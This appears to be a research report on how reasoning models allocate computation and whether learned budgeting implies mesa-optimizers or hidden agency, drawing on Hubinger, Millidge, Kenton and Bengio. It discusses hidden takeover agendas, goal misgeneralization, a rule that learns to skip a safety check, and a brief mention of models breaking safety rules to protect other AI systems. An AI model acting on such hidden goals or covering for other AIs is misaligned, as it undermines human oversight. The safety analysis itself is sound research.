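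He and colleagues studied stakes that are part of the task. They sorted 300 software repairs by the damage a wrong fix would do, from a misworded log message to silently corrupted data, and measured how long five models thought about each repair. The rank correlation between damage and reasoning length was zero for Qwen3-8B, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.24 for o4-mini, the last two on a sample of 171 repairs. Claude's reasoning was about 21 percent longer on the most serious repairs than on the least serious, and o4-mini's was 31 percent longer. The other two models hit the token limit too often for their reasoning lengths to be very informative.

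The bug reports contained enough information to identify most of the high-stakes repairs. A small language model that read only the report identified 89 percent of the most serious ones. When a scheduler used these predictions to choose a quarter of the repairs to send to stronger systems, 51 percent of the most serious repairs succeeded, compared with 19 percent when that quarter was chosen at random.

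The benefit of more thinking is $w\,\Delta$, the damage from an error multiplied by the increase in the chance of success, so higher stakes justify more thinking only where it raises that chance. He et al. found that a larger thinking budget did not consistently improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on these repairs, although making several separate attempts did. An ideal controller might therefore have ignored the stakes too. The small response in Claude and o4-mini doesn't show that the models compared values, since a model could have learned to write more about databases and permissions regardless of what depended on them.

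### Effort settings and stated budgets

Commercial models let users set how much effort goes into reasoning. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from "none" to "max", Claude accepts one from "low" to "max", and Gemini has a similar thinking level. A lower setting acts much like a higher price per token, and a learned stopping policy can respond to it if the setting was an input during training.

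The effort setting doesn't always have much effect on how long a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared two models at different effort levels on several kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the average length of reasoning was nearly the same at high and low effort. The setting made somewhat more difference on logic and relational problems, but far less than the type of task did. The paper therefore treats the setting as an upper limit on length and attributes most of the allocation of reasoning across tasks to patterns learned in training.

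Models can learn to work within a stated budget. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on exams of three mathematics problems: one easy, one moderate and one from the AIME competition. The model had to work through them in the given order within 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, it wrote a label predicting whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. A fourth label meant it would skip the problem.

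In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, with the labels adjusted to match the number of tokens it had used. Problems it never solved were labeled "skip". In the second stage, reinforcement learning on whole papers gave a point for each problem only if both the answer and the predicted length were right. The table shows the average number of problems solved out of three when the hardest came early.

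| Training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| First stage, without labels | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| First stage, with labels | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both stages, without labels | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Both stages, with labels | 0.93 | 1.12 |

With 512 tokens, the fully trained model did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 400 times its size and solved 0.49 problems on average. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to ration tokens, and a larger model may lack this ability because of how it was trained. The trained model also kept its lead over the original on sets of four and five problems, which were not in its training.

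Most of the improvement did not depend on predicting response length. With a 512-token budget, fine-tuning on correct answers without any length labels raised the score from 0.15 to 0.76, probably because the model learned to be brief. The labels did help when the budget was tighter than in training. They matched the actual lengths 87 to 92 percent of the time, but the reward would also produce this match if the model wrote to fit its label.

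It is also unclear how far the model responds to the budget stated in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues raised the budget from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the share of problems the model solved rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent. The model may have solved all the problems it could, or it may have learned one concise style for every budget. Stating a budget of 512 tokens while allowing 4,096 would help to separate these explanations. The experiment doesn't test stakes, because the model never saw the point values, which the researchers varied only when rescoring the same answers.

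### How people compare

People adjust how long they think to the value of thinking, at least roughly. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) compared how long players thought with how much they stood to gain from it. According to *Science of Chess*, a column on chess.com, they used the chess program Stockfish to pick one move after searching 1 level deep and another after searching 15 levels deep. The deeper search then rated both moves, and the difference between the ratings was the value of thinking further. Players took longer in positions where this value was high.

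A related analysis of online games found that players also think longer when they have more time on the clock, especially in positions where thinking helps more. Another, based on millions of moves, found that they adjust their thinking time less than an ideal agent would. A learned habit could explain much of this. Experienced players recognize the kinds of positions where a natural-looking move loses a piece, and can slow down there without estimating how much the extra time will help.

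*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) reports the experiments on stakes by Kool, Gershman and Cushman that Sripada describes. People made repeated two-step choices in two versions of a task, and planning ahead earned more than repeating what had worked before in only one version. Higher stakes increased planning only in that version, so people were responding to something like $w\,\Delta$ and not to $w$ alone. Nobody has yet shown this for a reasoning model's thinking time. However, people could have learned during the task whether planning earned more, then applied a rule that combines this with the stakes.

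In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) propose that people learn to predict how well each mental strategy will perform on a given problem, and choose the one that best balances performance against time and effort. In this report's terms, that is a learned value comparison. Their earlier paper, *When to use which heuristic* (2015), compared this idea with two older accounts of how people learn to choose strategies. All three could explain how people adapt when every problem is of the same type, but only the newer model explained how people switch strategies from one decision to the next when the types are mixed. This switching rules out a habit of using whatever has worked best overall, but it doesn't rule out a learned policy that responds to the features of each problem, because such a policy would also switch.

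## Does learned budgeting imply a controller guided by a utility?

An argument from good budgeting to hidden agency could run as follows.

1. A network that budgets well maximizes the benefit of its computation minus the price.
2. To maximize anything, a system must evaluate its options.
3. A system that scores its options and picks the highest is a utility-guided controller.
4. So a predictor that budgets its computation well contains a utility-guided controller.

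The second step fails. Something has to evaluate the options, but it doesn't have to be the network, and the evaluation doesn't have to happen at run time. A designer can evaluate them in advance, as with the rule that stops sampling at a fixed difference between successes and failures, or the evaluation can happen during training, as in Ehab and colleagues' method.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between being optimized and being an optimizer. The cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show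 whether a system does this, because one can always write down an objective that a bottle cap maximizes, such as behaving like a bottle cap, without explaining anything.

### Why training might build a comparison anyway

Even if good budgeting doesn't require comparing values, training might tend to produce such a comparison, because the number of cases to store without one grows quickly. Suppose a model can write more reasoning, use a calculator, search documents, draw a second answer or ask a larger model, and each option has ten possible prices. There are then 100,000 combinations of prices, and the best choice on a single problem can differ between them. To compare values, the network only has to estimate the benefit of each of the five options and subtract its price. A sixth tool would raise the number of combinations to a million but require only one more estimate and subtraction. A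 network can generalize instead of storing every case, but the comparison may be the simplest function that gets every case right.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar case for learned optimizers in general, for which they coined the name mesa-optimizers. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies $P$ bits, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can tune the response to each situation, which splits its bits $N$ ways, or build a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises. Building the procedure takes $f(x)$ bits. The best amount of search is then

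$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

For illustration, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search is hardly worth building when there are two kinds of situation, but with 200 it doubles the total and takes up all of the training effort.

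Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model, and its assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy fits budgeting badly when situations differ only in the penalty for computation. A penalty of 0.06 usually calls for the same decision as a penalty of 0.05, and doubling the reward for a right answer has the same effect as halving the penalty. The effective number of situations may therefore be small as long as penalties and tools resemble those in training. The model fits better when a network meets a new kind of tool, because experience with calculators doesn't show how much a document search will help.

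They also argue that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure can be more compact than the behaviour it produces. Directions through one long maze take more space to write down than a general path-finding program. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce one that solves every maze, even if it trained on only one maze. Comparing the benefit of further computation with the computing resources it uses could likewise be a compact solution to budgeting.

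### Why training might leave it out

Explicitly comparing the values of stopping and continuing takes computation at run time, and small errors in the estimates can misdirect a large budget. One-pass gates trained on measured benefit have also worked without estimating the two values separately. Penalizing a network for its computation may further favor such gates over explicit comparison. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimizers, because training then does more of the computation in advance and stores the results as heuristics. They expect recurrence and memory to encourage learned optimizers by allowing a longer internal process.

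Networks that budget their own computation can use loops or written reasoning to deliberate, but a penalty on each loop or token discourages this. A network is therefore unlikely to learn to deliberate at length about its budget. The penalty doesn't apply to a comparison within a single pass, which uses no extra loops or tokens. If training produces a comparison at all, it is more likely to be between two quickly guessed values than to involve simulating future reasoning.

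In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues also thought that most optimization would still happen during training, because developers spent far more computation on training models than on running them. This argument is weaker now that reasoning models routinely use large amounts of computation at run time.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes direct optimizers, which are planners that search at run time, from amortized optimizers, which are policies that apply what they learned in training. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one ends up with the best possible model of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the best solution to a new problem. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortized player has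 to see millions of games.

Millidge thinks amortized optimizers are likely to be much safer than direct ones, because they tend to stay close to their training data and to improve gradually as they grow. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. He also expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortized hybrid of the two, though he is very unsure of this. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a hybrid of this type, since its search starts from moves suggested by a learned policy and uses learned value estimates to avoid searching every line to the end. Comparing learned values to decide whether to stop has the same structure on a tiny scale, because it uses learned estimates to choose between two options.

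A system can search explicitly for an answer without explicitly evaluating how long to search. A chess program that examines exactly a million positions before every move searches for moves, but it never evaluates whether to search for longer. A reasoning model might likewise search for an answer step by step and stop by habit. Finding search inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network compares the values of stopping and continuing. In the Sokoban network, for example, routes for a box compete, but nobody has found a comparison between acting now and thinking for longer.

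Millidge doubts that a powerful direct optimizer would form within a single pass through an ordinary network, because the pass has a fixed length and little room for repeated steps. He is more concerned about optimizers that form across passes, with earlier passes leaving information in the text for later ones to use. His doubt therefore applies least to networks that can vary their own computation, since looped networks repeat their internal computation and reasoning models generate long text that later passes can use.

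### Does a controller that adapts count as an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition doesn't require the system to search or represent a utility. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

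Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. It would also reverse its choice if the ice made it slip three times out of four. These changes show that the mouse chooses a direction because of where it leads.

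A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. A designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training but would have been different if trained in a different environment.

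Whether a budgeting controller counts as an agent depends on the same choice. If the price in the ticket example rises from 0.05 to 0.25 per thousand tokens, the model should stop.

| Controller | Adapts without retraining? | Adapts if retraining counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed confidence threshold | No | Yes |
| Stopping policy trained at a single price | No | Yes |
| Stopping policy trained with the price as an input | Yes | Yes |
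| Value comparison that subtracts the current price | Yes | Yes |
| Value comparison with the old price built into its estimates | No | Yes |

A retrained threshold and a run-time comparison can therefore make identical decisions at every price and still get different verdicts. The definition also doesn't separate comparisons from habits. A stopping policy that takes the price as an input adapts without comparing anything, while a comparison with an outdated price in its estimates fails to adapt. (I.e., a price stated in the input counts as informing the controller, much as telling a person about a change does.)

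Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. By that standard nearly every trained controller is part of an agent, so the classification is little help in predicting what a particular network will do once its weights are fixed, but it matters more when retraining never stops. If a company adjusts a stopping threshold every night to whatever keeps the most users subscribed, the threshold is only a number, but the nightly process responds to how users behave and will keep shifting it in the company's favour.

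Whether a network seems to have a controller guided by a utility also depends on which parts the analyst considers together. In many reinforcement learning systems, a critic estimates the reward from each action, and an actor uses those estimates to choose what to do. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, while a coarser diagram of the whole system shows that it does. An analyst who examined only a halting gate could similarly miss an aim that arises from the gate and the rest of the network together.

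### Comparing computations and preferring outcomes

A network can compare the values of its own computations without having aims in the world, and the argument from budgeting to agency conflates the two. The ticket controller compares 0.75 with 0.60, each of which is the expected score for an answer minus the penalty for tokens. Neither number depends on whether the user buys the ticket, trusts the model or leaves it switched on. A controller of this kind is guided by a utility, but that utility covers only the answer and the computation used to produce it.

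A system can also have aims without comparing computations. A chess program that examines a fixed number of positions chooses moves aimed at winning, although it does not compute how long to search.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. An ordinary classifier isn't goal-directed in this sense, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does have a preference. If correct forecasts of rain and sunshine score equally, a controller that maximizes accuracy gains nothing by favouring either kind of weather. Researchers could therefore test a budgeting controller by swapping the outcomes in matched questions and checking whether it still uses the same amount of computation on each.

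This test is harder to apply when some errors count more than others. If developers give a missed storm double weight, a good controller will compute longer whenever a storm is possible, and this weighting is a preference by the paper's definition. But it is a preference about forecast errors, and the controller can't satisfy it by preventing storms if its only choice is whether to keep computing.

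The first claim could still lead to the second. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other optimizers, such as people, could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. A general procedure for comparing computations might likewise come to compare actions, especially in a network that can already predict what those actions would cause. The procedure would still need a source of preferences among the results, which learning to budget doesn't supply.

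### What the Scientist AI proposal allows

The Scientist AI is a predictor without goals that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025. It relies on amortized inference because exact answers to most questions would require summing over far too many possible explanations. When the network deliberates for longer, it generates explanations and arguments before it settles on a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests training the generator to favour short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. That objective combines a benefit with something like a penalty for length, but it applies during training. The proposal thus already points towards amortized budgeting, although it doesn't specify what determines when the predictor stops.

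The 2026 version has a separate module, the Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to a question. The predictor estimates how likely those statements are and averages over several sets of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an amortized way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

They also allow a learned component to choose which tools to call, provided that its criterion for a successful call is improvement in the training objective, not effects in the world. A call improves the objective if it brings the predictor's answers closer to the probabilities that follow from the predictor's data and prior assumptions. So the proposal permits a controller that selects computations by their value, but restricts what that value can be.

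Accuracy is a safe objective only under certain conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore permit a tool call only if it reduces error on the current question, and they rule out any training signal based on the consequences of releasing a prediction. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions. A stopping rule trained on graded answers and token counts from a fixed dataset seems to satisfy these conditions. A rule trained on whether users came back the next day would violate them, even if it were just a single threshold.

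The 2025 paper treats a tight computing budget as a protection against hidden agendas. A network that used some of its limited capacity to plan a takeover would predict less accurately elsewhere, and training would penalize that. This reasoning doesn't apply to a budgeting controller, because directing computation to where it helps most improves the network's predictions. So the pressure that discourages hidden agendas could also encourage the network to compare computations.

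For the remaining danger, that training happens to produce a harmful predictor, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before any training, all possible predictors can be sorted into groups with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. Hypothetically, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect both quantities to be small because harmful errors would have to be coordinated, but they don't measure either.

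The bound applies whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary approximation, so a budgeting controller needs no separate proof. Its stopping rule still deserves close examination because it governs how thoroughly the predictor processes every question, and one flaw could cause many related errors. For example, a rule that always stopped early on questions about slow-acting harms might make the predictor repeatedly underestimate those harms, without any goal behind the pattern. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation error may be large, which would help if the predictor can detect that it stopped too soon.

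### Habits with bad objectives

An amortized rule can be unsafe even if it never compares values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recounts an experiment in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was usually at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to pursue something that only coincided with it in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical failure, in which an agent trained to reach red doors goes to other red objects once the doors are blue. They have an internal optimizer in mind, but a habit of moving towards red things would fail in the same way.

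Bad objectives can also come from the training text. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by learning to continue human writing, and that this could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. A drive learned by imitation could shape a model's behaviour whether or not the model compares the values of its computations. Millidge says the safety of amortized systems depends on their training data as well as on the reward. If the data contain harmful behaviour, a system that stays close to the data will reproduce it.

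A learned budgeting rule can do harm even if no utility guides it. Suppose a safety check changes a model's answer on 5 of every 1,000 training questions and gains 1 point each time. The average gain is 0.005 points, so if training deducts 0.05 points for each check, the model learns to skip it. Developers then use the model for work in which each mistake the check would have corrected loses 100 points. The average gain from checking is now 0.5 points, ten times the penalty, but the model still follows the old rule and skips the check. A controller that compared values and received the new stakes as an input would run the check, so the explicit design is safer here. An auditor looking for a hidden utility in the amortized rule would find none, and would have to test the model at the new stakes to discover the problem.
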